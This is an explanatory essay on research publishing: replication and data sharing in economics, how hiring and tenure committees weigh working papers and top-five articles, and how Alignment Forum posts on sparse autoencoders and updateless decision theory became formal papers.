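Many leading economics journals now require authors to publish their data and code with the article. Some employ a data editor, who enforces the rule and checks that the files produce the results. In journals studied by the Institute for Replication, the share of articles with such files rose from 59 percent in 2014 to about 90 percent in 2021–23. At journals that appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came within a year.

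Journal policies on sharing or checking data and code seem to make results easier to reproduce. In *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, Saunders reports a 2026 study by Miske and colleagues across the social sciences. They could precisely reproduce 70.5 percent of papers from journals with such a policy and 40.7 percent from journals without one. Most economics and political science journals had these policies and few journals in other fields did, so part of the gap may reflect differences between fields.

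In finance, Gao and Xiao's agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers and had to rebuild most of the rest from the original databases. They reproduced 42 percent of the main estimates, about half the rate the Institute for Replication achieved with authors' own files. When the agents found an author's materials, their success rate was 46 percentage points higher, though part of that gap may arise because authors who share their files also do more careful work. The agents sometimes had to use substitute data, so a failure to reproduce a result doesn't mean the author got it wrong.

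Shared data and code let other researchers test how robust a result is and find mistakes that no referee could see in the manuscript. In the Institute's project, though, results were no more robust when authors supplied their raw data or the code for cleaning it. Many authors still share only the cleaned data. About 30 percent of the articles in the project came with both the raw data and the code that prepared it, and without those files a reader can't check how the final dataset was made.

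Code checks would not have settled the doubts about Toner-Rodgers's paper either, because code run on an invented dataset will still produce the published tables. Checking where data came from requires someone to contact the company or agency that supplied them, and few journals do that routinely.

Rerunning an analysis also takes people a long time. The Institute's teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article. AI agents could reduce that time. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the methods. According to the Hindustan Times, mistakes by the AI and problems in the human work accounted for roughly equal shares of the discrepancies, and the human share grew as the models improved. Someone still has to investigate each discrepancy before accusing an author of an error.

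The journals' rules on sharing data and code apply only at publication, often years after the working paper has reached reporters and officials. Authors could post their data and code with the first draft, unless the data are confidential. A reader who doubted a result could then rerun the analysis that week, without waiting for a journal to find referees.

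## What do hiring and tenure committees count?

Economics departments usually hire new PhDs based on a working paper and grant tenure based on journal articles. The same manuscript can get an economist her first job and then count against her six years later if no journal has accepted it by then.

### Hired on an unpublished paper

A doctoral student applies to many employers at once in the autumn of her final year. She sends her CV, her job market paper and usually three letters of recommendation. Departments interview a shortlist, then invite a handful to campus for a "flyout", a day or so of meetings built around a seminar. *A Guide and Advice for Economists* (2016), an IZA discussion paper, describes the American version of this process. Columbia University's economics department has one committee to place its own students and another to recruit other universities' students. In *Fall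 24 Job Market with Mark Dean Wojciech Kopzuk Yeon Koo Che* (2024), the two committees explained the market to students together, reasoning that other departments probably look for much the same things as Columbia does.

The job market paper counts most because it is the best evidence of what the candidate can do without her advisers. A committee with hundreds of applications can't read every paper closely, so it reads only the abstract and introduction of most. Specialists in the department read the shortlisted papers closely, and can judge the question, method and execution without relying on a journal's decision.

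The letters cover what the paper can't show, such as how much of the idea came from the adviser and how the student compares with earlier ones who now hold good posts. Advisers want their students to get jobs, so readers expect some inflation. But advisers write to the same departments year after year, and one who oversells a weak student will find it harder to place a strong one later. Letters from well-known professors are easier to interpret, which is another advantage for students at the leading departments.

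The candidate defends her job market paper at a campus seminar in front of the people who will vote on her. This is the part of the hiring process most like refereeing. The audience will probably notice if she doesn't understand the weak points of her method, and the department can decide within weeks.

Most candidates have no publications. McFall, Murray-Close, Willis and Chen surveyed new PhDs who entered the market between 2007 and 2010, and 28 percent had a publication of some kind, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is the economics job market worth it?* (2014). A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog profiled recent candidates partly to reassure students who worried that they needed publications or revise-and-resubmits (R&Rs). Either one helps, because it shows that a journal's editors are interested in the work. But committees can infer little from the lack of both when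 a candidate's main paper is only a few months old.

Hiring this way is quick but not very accurate. *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics* counted graduates' publications in "AER equivalents", which give an article in a lesser journal a fraction of the credit for one in the *American Economic Review*. Six years after graduation, the median PhD from the top ten departments had published less than 0.03 AER equivalents. Many of those graduates had presumably taken jobs that don't require publications, so the low counts don't all reflect hiring mistakes. But a degree from a famous department didn't guarantee more publications. At the 85th percentile of their class, graduates of Carnegie Mellon had published more than graduates of Chicago, Pennsylvania, Stanford or Berkeley.

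### Counting top-five articles

By the tenure decision, a department expects a candidate to have published in journals. Heckman and Moktan (2018), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, measured how much the top-five journals matter for tenure. James Heckman is a Nobel laureate and, as the paper discloses, a paid editor of one of the five, the *Journal of Political Economy*.

They used archived copies of the websites of the top 35 US economics departments to list everyone hired to a tenure-track post between 1996 and 2010. They took tenure decisions and dates from CVs and public announcements, and publications from a citation database. Only 26 to 31 percent of these economists, depending on the rank of the department, received tenure in their first post, after an average of 5.4 to 7.0 years. Many of the others moved to lower-ranked departments, while some left early for a post as good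 or better.

The researchers then estimated both the probability of receiving tenure in the first post and the rate of receiving it, meaning how quickly economists who don't yet have tenure are getting it. Both estimates adjust for the total number of publications, coauthors, gender, the quality of the PhD programme and how often other researchers cited the work.

| Articles in the top five | Increase in rate, October 2018 version | Increase in rate, March 2019 version | Predicted probability of tenure in first post, March 2019 version |
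|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Two | 260% | 230% | 43% |
| Three | 370% | 310% | 62% |

The increases are relative to economists with a similar number of publications but none in the top five. Articles in other journals were associated with much smaller increases. Among the other groups of journals, the highest predicted probability was 25 percent, for two articles in the best field journals.

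The 370 percent figure is an increase in the rate at which economists receive tenure, not in their overall probability of getting it. Such an increase in probability would be impossible for most candidates, since someone with a one-in-four chance would end up with a chance of 118 percent. Suppose that 4 percent of the untenured economists with no top-five article receive tenure each year. A 310 percent increase would raise that to 16.4 percent. If nobody left, about 25 percent of economists would have tenure after seven years at the lower rate, and about 71 percent at the higher one. Fewer than three times as many people would get tenure, even though the rate is about four times as high.

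The lower figures are also the later ones. Heckman and Moktan's IZA discussion paper of October 2018 gives 370 percent, as does their column that November summarising the work for a wider audience. The *Journal of Economic Literature* published the final version in June 2020.

Expectations differ across departments. At the five highest-ranked departments, economists who received tenure had on average 2.7 more articles in the top five journals after eight years than those who didn't. The gap was 1.4 at departments ranked 6 to 15. Economists with a single top-five article had a 20 percent chance of tenure in the top ten departments and a 39 percent chance at those ranked 21 to 35, although the samples are too small to be sure the difference is real.

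### Is the label or the paper being rewarded?

Better economists probably write better papers, publish more of them in the top five and get tenure more often, so a department could ignore journal names and still produce the pattern in the table. Heckman and Moktan tried to account for this by comparing economists with similar citation counts.

In one comparison, the researchers took economists whose first post had ended by 2008 and who had published at least three articles, and ranked them by the citations those articles had received by 2018. Economists in the bottom quarter with two or three top-five articles were much more likely to have received tenure than those in the top quarter with none. The American Economic Association's *The tyranny of the top five* (2020) identifies the chart of this result as the study's central chart. The groups were small, and the researchers couldn't adjust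 for differences between departments.

Heckman and Moktan acknowledge that citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. The data don't include outside letters, teaching records or committees' opinions of the papers. Top-five referees may reward care or originality that citations don't measure, in which case publication in those journals is evidence of quality even after the statistical controls. But economists may also cite top-five articles partly because of where they appeared, in which case a top-five article may be weaker than a field-journal article with the same number of citations.

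A committee that voted in 2006 couldn't see citation counts from 2018. It had to guess which of a few recent, hardly cited articles would matter. Preferring the candidate with top-five articles may have been a sensible guess, even where it later turned out wrong.

Young economists think that publishing in a top-five journal counts in itself, apart from the quality of the article. Heckman and Moktan surveyed assistant and associate professors at the top 50 US departments, and 308 of them (40 percent) responded. Asked to rank eight influences on tenure, respondents put the number of top-five articles first, outside letters second, articles in other journals third and books last. They also considered two candidates who were identical except that one had published in the top five and the other had published equally good articles elsewhere. If only quality mattered, each would have an even chance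 of being preferred. In every group of departments, respondents on average gave the top-five candidate at least an 89 percent chance.

Most of the people who reported these beliefs hadn't sat on a tenure committee, and the researchers had to end the survey early after some of those invited complained that it might identify them. But the beliefs are enough to change how people behave. An assistant professor who expects her department to count top-five articles will choose projects that might lead to one, whether or not her senior colleagues would have read her other work with an open mind.

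### Papers still under review

An economist coming up for tenure usually has some papers that no journal has accepted, and committees look at them. According to Heckman and Moktan, faculty in meetings and outside reviewers in their letters often mention the top-five articles a candidate has "in the pipeline" as well as those already accepted.

An R&R from a top-five journal is the most valuable of these. It shows that an editor and referees thought the paper might be good enough. But the committee can't easily tell whether the remaining demands are trivial or fatal, so it has to discount the paper by the chance of rejection. Suppose a candidate has two top-five articles and an R&R for a third, and seven in ten such R&Rs end in acceptance. Weighting the table's 43 and 62 percent probabilities by those odds gives her roughly a 56 percent chance of tenure. A second-round R&R with a short list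 of demands should be worth more than a first-round one.

Some committees rely on a single journal's decision instead of an average. The macroeconomist Roger Farmer gives a second-hand example in *How to Fix the Curse of the Five*. A friend told him about a junior colleague whose department proposed to make tenure depend on whether a particular journal accepted one paper. The friend asked why the department would delegate the decision to the editor of the *American Economic Review*.

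Committees discount a working paper more heavily if it has no revise-and-resubmit (R&R), and more still as it ages. Nobody expects a journal to have accepted a job market paper in its first year, but if it is still unpublished after five years, a committee will suspect that several journals have turned it down. Economists also commonly assume that an article published outside the top five journals was first rejected by one of them. A heavily cited working paper can still help a candidate if the outside letter writers have read it and say so.

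### The last safe submission date

The invented economist who studied free bus passes started her post in September 2016. Suppose her university decides on tenure in her sixth year and sends her file to outside experts at the start of that year, in September 2021. That gives her five years to get papers accepted, not six.

Now suppose that two journals reject her next paper after sending it to referees, and that each attempt takes six months, including the time to prepare the paper for the next journal. The third journal accepts it after two years. The process takes 36 months, so she must first submit the paper by September 2018, only two years into the job.

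| What happens to the paper | Months needed | Latest first submission |
|---|---|---|
| First journal accepts it after two years | 24 | September 2019 |
| Two desk rejections costing a month in total, then a two-year review | 25 | August 2019 |
| Two refereed rejections, then a two-year review | 36 | September 2018 |
| Two refereed rejections, then a 50-month review | 62 | July 2016 |

The last row uses the 90th-percentile wait at leading economics journals in 2020, which means a tenth of articles took at least that long. On that schedule, she would have had to submit the paper before she started the job. Even September 2018 is safe only if the third journal is no slower than average. She might have another six months if the department considers news that arrives while it deliberates. An acceptance counts as soon as the letter comes, so she needn't allow for the wait until print.

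Two years is a short time for an assistant professor to move to a new city, prepare courses and take a new project from an idea to a finished manuscript. Her job market paper therefore still matters after she is hired, because it is the one paper she can submit at once. In the earlier example, she submitted it in the month she arrived and had an acceptance within three years, despite two rejections. If she spends her first two years polishing it instead, she has no slack left. The limited time also favours short projects over those that need years of data collection, and it gives her a reason to skip the top-five journal where she is least likely to be accepted.

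Longer delays have made it harder for young economists to build the record that earlier generations had. In *The Effects of Publication Lags on Life-Cycle Research Productivity in Economics* (2013), which Hadavand and colleagues draw on, Conley, Crucini, Driskill and Önder compared people who received economics PhDs in the United States and Canada between 1986 and 2000. At the same stage of their careers, the later graduates had published fewer articles, after adjusting for journal quality. The decline was less evident when the researchers counted pages instead, because articles had become longer. Slower journals would reduce the number of articles, but so would lower acceptance rates, and the comparison can't separate the two. Either way, committee members who expect candidates to have as many articles as they had at the same stage are setting a harder standard than the one they met.

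### Longer reviews for women

Women have less time to publish before tenure review if journals take longer over their papers. Alexander, Gorelkina and colleagues (2021), in *Gender and the time cost of peer review*, studied 2,359 articles that *Energy Economics*, a leading field journal, had published by June 2019. They compared papers with similar citation counts and mostly classified them by the corresponding author's gender.

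Referees took 4 to 10 days longer on women's papers in each round. Women's papers also went through slightly more rounds, and their authors spent 11 to 31 days longer on each revision. In total, a woman's paper spent about one to two months longer under review. The gap was 18 to 29 days in less detailed records from 32 other economics and finance journals. Over ten papers, these gaps add up to 6 to 20 extra months.

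Hengel, one of the four researchers, had earlier found a larger difference at two top general journals, where women's papers spent three to six months longer under review than comparable papers by men. With a six-month gap, the deadline in the bus-pass example would be March 2018 instead of September 2018.

The gaps at *Energy Economics* shrank and eventually disappeared as a referee reviewed more papers. Alexander and colleagues conclude that inexperienced referees are less sure how to judge women's work and ask for more revisions as a precaution. If so, editors could help by sending more of women's papers to experienced referees. The extra revision time is harder to interpret, because women with more childcare or teaching may have fewer hours a week for the same revisions. The study also covers only papers the journal accepted.

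Heckman and Moktan found that men received tenure at a 44 percent higher rate than women with similar publications. Women took longer but were no less likely to receive it eventually, after accounting for their publications and other characteristics. Only about a fifth of the economists in the sample were women, and Heckman and Moktan had no data on who had children. Many universities let new parents stop the tenure clock, but the paper cites research by Antecol, Bedard and Stearns showing that these policies, when open to both sexes, lowered women's tenure rates in economics but not men's.

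### The dispute over the top five

Heckman and Moktan want departments to stop using top-five articles as a measure of achievement. They point to influential work that appeared elsewhere, including seven of the 20 most cited articles on RePEc. Robert Lucas's *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, one of the most cited articles in the field, appeared in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*. Three journals outside the top five published 13.6 percent of the most cited 1 percent of articles that appeared in 30 economics journals between 2000 and 2010. The top five also differ a lot from each other. The median article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* had more citations than 58 percent of articles in the *Review of Economic Studies*, which is in the top five.

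The same data partly support the defenders. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *American Economic Review* alone published 30 percent of the most cited articles. About three-quarters of top-five articles had more citations than the median article in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, a leading field journal. Publication in the top five therefore helps predict a paper's influence, at least as measured by citations, but it doesn't justify treating every top-five article as better than every article published elsewhere.

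Defenders also have a practical case, some of which Heckman and Moktan concede. Economics has become so large and specialised that a macroeconomist on a tenure committee may be unable to judge a paper in econometrics. General journals certify that work for her, and they give young researchers a reason to write for readers outside their own specialty. Critics told Heckman and Moktan that their proposed alternative, reading candidates' papers, takes too long and that quality is subjective. They replied that a department whose members find it a burden to evaluate a colleague's work has little reason to exist.

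That reply is fair about the time, since a few days' reading is short compared with the 30 years a tenured economist may stay. It is weaker on favouritism. Colleagues who like a candidate, or who want an ally in the department, can persuade themselves that her unpublished papers are brilliant. Journal referees have less reason to do this because they don't have to work alongside her.

Journals also publish more papers by economists with connections to their editors. Between 2000 and 2016, Harvard economists wrote or co-wrote 24.7 percent of the articles in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which Harvard's department edits. Their share was 11.9 percent at the *American Economic Review*, which had no Harvard editors in that period. The *Journal of Political Economy* drew 14.3 percent of its articles from Chicago, its home department. Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons found that economists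 publish twice as many papers in a journal while a colleague edits it, but also that articles with such connections receive 5 to 25 percent more citations. Editors may therefore be using what they know about colleagues' work to pick good papers. Whether or not they are, an assistant professor without such connections is at a disadvantage, and this affects her tenure decision if her department counts top-five articles.

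Heckman and Moktan also argue that the standard discourages original work, because follow-up studies are easier for referees to approve. Heckman recalls many young economists rejecting a promising project because they thought it wouldn't lead to a top-five article. Heckman and Moktan acknowledge that they don't prove the standard has changed what economists study, but the incentive is clear.

Other critics would still count articles but change how they are counted. Farmer would give more than five journals equal weight and judge junior economists on their best three articles, which would at least reduce the reward for volume. Another Nobel laureate, George Akerlof, wants top-five articles to matter less in tenure decisions and would have economists "shame" deans who only count them. Heckman and Moktan's plan goes further and would change the relationship between working papers and journals.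 If committees seriously read unpublished papers, a working paper could help an economist win tenure, as it already helps win a first job, and a slow journal would do less damage to a career.

### Business schools and central banks

These findings come from economics departments. Many economists work in business schools, whose finance departments generally focus on three finance journals, the *Journal of Finance*, the *Journal of Financial Economics* and the *Review of Financial Studies*. In Heckman and Moktan's citation data, the median article in the *Journal of Finance* had more citations than 61 percent of top-five articles. An economist's best paper may count for much less if she moves from one kind of department to the other.

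Central banks and international organisations recruit from the same pool of new PhDs as universities, and the World Bank's research group interviews job market candidates. Their economists typically divide their time between research and policy analysis, and they don't usually face a single all-or-nothing vote after six years. Publications can still help them win promotion or return to a university. But an official who needs an estimate for next month's meeting can use a working paper as soon as it is ready, so at these employers a working paper can help an economist's career before a journal publishes it.

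## How do alignment forum posts become formal papers today?

Many alignment forum posts never become formal papers, and a researcher may publish one with no plans beyond reading the comments. Authors who want a formal version can rewrite the post as an arXiv preprint or submit it to a machine learning conference or one of its workshops. Workshops usually review papers more lightly and leave authors free to publish the work elsewhere. Researchers at AI companies sometimes instead publish a long report on the company's website, without review by journal referees.

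### How the Alignment Forum chooses posts

The Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015, according to the EA Forum. Its developers, Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock, wrote in the launch FAQ that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could now review work faster and more comprehensively. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) called bringing new people into the field one of the core goals, and the site launched with introductory series of posts by established researchers.

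The developers used "peer review" to mean that readers would vote and comment after publication. This can be much quicker than refereeing, and anyone can read the criticism. But a forum reader can vote after two paragraphs and needn't check the parts that don't interest her, whereas a referee has agreed to read the whole manuscript.

The forum also welcomes work too informal to count as a working paper in economics. Its rule of thumb is that a thought worth raising at a research workshop or with a lab colleague is worth posting. Before the launch, 34 early users rated how often they wanted to see different kinds of content, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical research scored 4.4, new machine learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of methods and background assumptions 4.1. A post can therefore be a complete study or the equivalent of a seminar remark, and an outsider can't tell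 which from the format.

The forum is more selective about people than about posts. It had about 50 to 100 members at launch, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, a 2021 update, gives the same range. Members can post without review and promote anyone's LessWrong post to the forum. To join, a candidate usually needs several existing members to be excited about their work, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. The NBER also selects people, and outsiders need an affiliated coauthor.

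Outsiders have had an easier way onto the Alignment Forum since August 2021, when non-members became able to submit posts directly. A submitted post appears on LessWrong at once, and the forum promises a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation for any rejection. Administrators can use the reaction on LessWrong in deciding. The forum's managers accept that they will turn away some good posts to keep the rest worth reading.

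Votes give each post and each author a score called karma. The Alignment Forum keeps its karma separate from that of LessWrong, the larger site, so readers can see how forum members rated a post and how LessWrong users did. By 2021, several hundred people had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or about 4.5 comments per post. Some of those comments were probably as useful as a referee report, while others were probably just a line of thanks.

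Each December, LessWrong users also nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which have proved most valuable. The delay helps because readers know by then whether anyone has used a post's ideas. However, reviewers choose what to review, so a technical post that few people understood when it was published may not get a closer reading in the review.

### Sparse autoencoders: from an interim report to ICLR

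Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network does internally. This is hard partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A possible reason is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations instead of its own neuron. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, an explainer from June 2023, gives the example of a language model that outputs "prince" because its activations combine strong "royal" and "young" features with a weak "male" one. A researcher sees only the combined activations and has to work out which features they contain.

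In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed a simple way of doing this in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture is an AI safety company where they worked at the time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer, which learns to rebuild another network's activations from as few parts as possible. Training minimises

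reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the hidden layer's activations)

where λ is the price of using a part. If λ is too low, the autoencoder rebuilds the activations well from parts that needn't match any real feature. If λ is too high, it switches almost everything off.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated twice as many features as the data had dimensions, mixed a few at a time, and measured how closely each true feature matched the nearest one the autoencoder had learned. The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely for values of λ spanning nearly a factor of ten. It also worked when the hidden layer had up to eight times as many units as there were true features, which was encouraging because nobody knows how many features a real model has.

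The correct features of a real model aren't known, so they looked for indirect signs of success. One was whether autoencoders of different sizes learned the same features. They reasoned that autoencoders would be more likely to agree if they had found the correct features, because there are many incorrect sets and only one correct one. When they tried this on a small language model with six layers, the results looked quite different from those on the artificial data, and they couldn't tell whether the method had worked.

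A journal would probably have sent back the Sparse Coding interim research report because half of it was missing. The team posted it anyway so that others could work on the problem in parallel, and warned readers that it wasn't a "polished research product". In April 2023 they followed it with *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, a set of slides on a tiny language model, which they called "very small and scrappy".

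Conjecture's code was proprietary, so another forum post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reproduced the results on artificial data and released public code. The post also lists replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Three replications within months is more checking than most economics papers get before or after publication, though all three covered the easy half of the problem.

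The formal paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024), appeared on arXiv in September 2023, nine months after the first post. NeurIPS listed it that year, and ICLR published it in 2024. Sharkey was the only one of the original three among its five authors. They applied the method to real language models and found, using automated scoring, that its features were easier to interpret than those from other methods.

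The formal paper also included a causal test, which the interim report lacked. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", where the right answer is "Mary". By altering individual features, the researchers could find which ones were responsible for the answer more precisely than earlier methods allowed.

The formal version mostly added experiments that weren't in the 2022 post. The contribution of ICLR's reviewers is less clear. The abstract is much the same in the 2023 and 2024 listings, which suggests that the main claims were in place before the reviewers saw the paper. Economists' main estimates also seldom change much in review.

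Anthropic took the company route in October 2023, when its researchers published a larger study of sparse autoencoders on the web, crediting both the interim reports and the new preprint. They trained the autoencoders on eight billion data points from a one-layer model and split its 512 neurons into as many as 131,000 features. Few academic groups could have afforded to repeat the study at the time.

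Researchers now cite all of these versions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites the forum report, the conference paper and Anthropic's web report together when it introduces the method. It also found that sparse autoencoders got broadly similar quality scores whether the underlying language model was trained or had random weights, so a good score can't show by itself that the features reflect something the model learned. This is awkward for all three reports because it weakens the case from automated scores, though it doesn't undo the causal test, which is a different kind of evidence. The finding came out a year after ICLR accepted the conference paper.

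### Updateless decision theory: from a post to proofs

The second idea took much longer. Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose. Dai wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory soon, so Dai would combine ideas from the forum's discussions with some of his own. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its source code and a record of everything it has seen.

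The name updateless decision theory (UDT) came later. Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier, illustrates the theory. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads. Should you pay?

According to the two standard theories, you should refuse, since paying now only loses $10. Under UDT, you should do what you would have wanted to commit to before the toss. Someone who pays averages ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and someone who refuses gets nothing, so you should pay.

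Dai's first version chose one action at a time, so an agent could fail to coordinate with itself. He corrected this in another post in February 2010. Suppose you must press a red or green button twice, with your memory of the first press erased, though you are told which attempt you are on. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If you think you will press red on the other attempt with probability *p*, and your present choice doesn't alter that estimate, then red is worth 5*p* and green is worth 10(1 − *p*). Red looks better whenever *p* is above two-thirds, so you can end up with $5 instead of $10. The corrected version, UDT 1.1, picks green twice because it chooses a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation.

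McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restated this as a formula. For each policy *f*, the agent works out

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of a possible history *E* if the agent follows *f*, *U*(*E*) is how much it values that history, and the sum covers all the histories. It then follows the policy with the highest total. The formula made the theory precise, but it didn't prove anything about how such an agent would behave.

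Alignment researchers particularly wanted to know whether an agent using UDT would keep using it. An AI system might be able to rewrite its own code, so a safe design is of limited use if the system has reason to change it. A property "tiles" if an agent with that property isn't motivated to remove it. In August 2024, fifteen years after Dai's post, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* noted that no theorem showing that UDT tiles was known. UDT had seemed likely to tile because it already does whatever the agent would have committed to.

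*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, March 2025) contains three proofs. The first is very short and covers UDT 1.1. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that it rewards an agent only for its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves identically from the outside without modifying anything. In a fair world both policies have the same expected value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

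Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 picks every response in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later decision it can't already predict. They went back to the older version, which chooses one action at a time, and proved a second theorem by adding the assumption that the agent doesn't fall into traps like the one with the buttons. They criticised that assumption as bold and unjustifiable because it comes close to what they wanted to prove.

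The third theorem instead makes more detailed assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows its later choices will come from the same decision rule but not what they will be, and that each self-modification changes only one response. The most demanding assumption is that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be without knowing which choice it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move is before you have found it. They call all the results "mathematical sketches" and list these weaknesses themselves.

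Formal publication helped here because it set out the theory's assumptions. In 2009 a reader could find the theory attractive without being able to say what it required. Readers can now see that one theorem is nearly trivial and that another depends on an agent evaluating a move it hasn't thought of. This is progress, but it falls well short of proving that a realistic AI system would keep its safeguards.

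*Understanding Trust* was one of the 2024 papers from ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment research, according to *Understanding Trust project update*. A second paper, for ILIAD 2025, dropped the assumption that self-modifications are a separate class of actions whose effects are certain. It assumed instead that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. The first paper still drew on forum work, and five of its 16 references are LessWrong posts.

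Demski has since gone back to LessWrong to plan the next theorem and win over friends who still doubt UDT. In *Coherent Care*, he discusses a puzzle in which Omega fills a large transparent box only if you would leave a small one behind, and he says UDT advises leaving the small box even when you can see that the large one is empty. A commenter objected that, as Demski had worded it, Omega considers only what you would do on seeing a full box, so someone who sees an empty one would lose nothing by taking the small box. The objection looks right for that wording, and a good referee should catch this kind of error. A journal would have made Demski fix the example before publication, but a later reader of the post will find the objection only by scrolling down to the comments.

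Demski's priorities have also changed. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, quotes him as putting work closer to what happens at the leading AI companies ahead of perfecting decision theory. Alignment research changes direction so quickly that it can't always wait fifteen years for the proofs.

### Should more posts go on arXiv?

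In August 2022, alignment researchers argued on LessWrong about whether to post their work to arXiv. Supporters said that a preprint reaches people who never visit the forum and shows up in Google Scholar, which counts its citations. Machine learning researchers may also hesitate to cite a forum post, or may take a paper more seriously if they don't associate it with LessWrong.

The most concrete argument came from a former research consultant who, when preparing evidence summaries for industry and government, almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and the publication databases didn't index. If that practice is common, officials who rely on such summaries may never see even an excellent forum post.

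Another argument was that somebody could claim an idea from a post as their own, because posts don't count as publications. That worry seems weaker, since a post has a public date, as a working paper does, and researchers do cite posts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Dai's 2009 post, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) cites a 2005 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. However, these papers come from specialists in closely related theory who would have known where to look, so they don't show that a researcher from another field would have found the posts.

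The effort needed to turn a forum post into a paper varies widely. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said that submitting one usually took him less than 15 minutes, but his work was already written in paper form. David Manheim, who turned several pieces of forum work into preprints, and his coauthor Issa Rice gave figures for the whole process, including the rewriting.

| Work | Before conversion | Extra work for the arXiv version |
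|---|---|---|
| Types of Goodhart's law (how a measure fails once it becomes a target) | Well under 300 hours on the post, plus perhaps 50 on comments and discussion | About 100 hours |
| Why people work on the theory of agents | Under 20 hours of writing | Roughly 110 to 150 hours |
| A project modelling risks from advanced AI | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours and about $2,000 of editing |

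Most of these numbers are estimates from memory, but Rice logged his own 89 hours on the second project. At 40 hours a week, that conversion took the two of them a combined three to four weeks or so, several times longer than writing the post. Manheim thought the additional text, figures and references were valuable, but not the work of adopting a scholarly style and struggling with page margins. The Goodhart paper had also collected more than 50 citations by then.

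Manheim's experience suggests that if a post's argument has gaps that outside readers would notice, converting it into a paper forces the author to fill them. If the argument is already complete, much of the work is formatting, which an organisation could pay someone else to do.

arXiv may reject even a properly formatted paper. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum wrote a post on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Nanda first uploaded the post as a PDF, which arXiv's moderators rejected as a blog post. He paid someone about $200 to typeset it properly, but the moderators rejected that version too, without giving a reason. An expanded paper based on the work later appeared at ICLR 2023, so the moderators' decision was evidently a poor guide to the quality of the research.

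Others had no trouble, including Manheim when he had no university affiliation. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who has put many safety papers on arXiv, advised authors to follow the format of a major conference. He also suggested not posting anything that had taken less than 300 hours. That rule looks too strict, since the Goodhart post would barely have qualified even with the time for discussion and conversion included. He wanted a high bar because, if alignment researchers flooded arXiv with half-finished thoughts, its moderators might become more suspicious of all of them.

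Since then, arXiv has made it harder to post conceptual work. On 31 October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Workshop review would generally not be enough. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting new results, as much alignment writing does. The rule covers the Computers and Society category, which Hendrycks had recommended for such pieces, because it is part of the computer science section.

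The rule reverses the economists' order, because a position paper on alignment must now be accepted by a reviewed venue before arXiv will take it. The rule doesn't affect papers that report experiments, such as Huben and colleagues', or papers that prove theorems. For conceptual work, the forum post is now more likely to be the only public version for months or years.

### Finding the right reviewers

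Machine learning conferences avoid the worst of the delays in economics, but they may not match an unusual paper with a reviewer who knows the subject. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 submissions to its main track in 2025. A conference that size needs tens of thousands of reviews within a few weeks, so its organisers rely heavily on software to assign papers to reviewers. A paper that uses logic to study whether a hypothetical agent would rewrite itself may go to someone who has never seen the question before, though a paper on a common topic will probably reach a knowledgeable reviewer.

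Such a reviewer can still check whether a proof follows from its assumptions, but she may not know whether the assumptions are interesting or whether a forum post made the same point in 2014. She is also likely to ask for experiments. Huben and colleagues could supply them, so their paper suited ICLR, but it isn't obvious what experiment would have improved the UDT theorems. It is unclear how often alignment papers get unsuitable reviewers, so authors may be blaming reviewers for rejections their papers deserved.

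Some researchers would rather avoid conferences and journals. One commenter on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post about making work legible to academics, said that other fields should move towards the Alignment Forum's way of publishing. Another, who had come from neuroscience, said that waiting for reviews instead of reading them in the comments was an "insane slowdown". The same commenter added that experts mostly discuss journal articles in private, while anyone can learn from a forum discussion.

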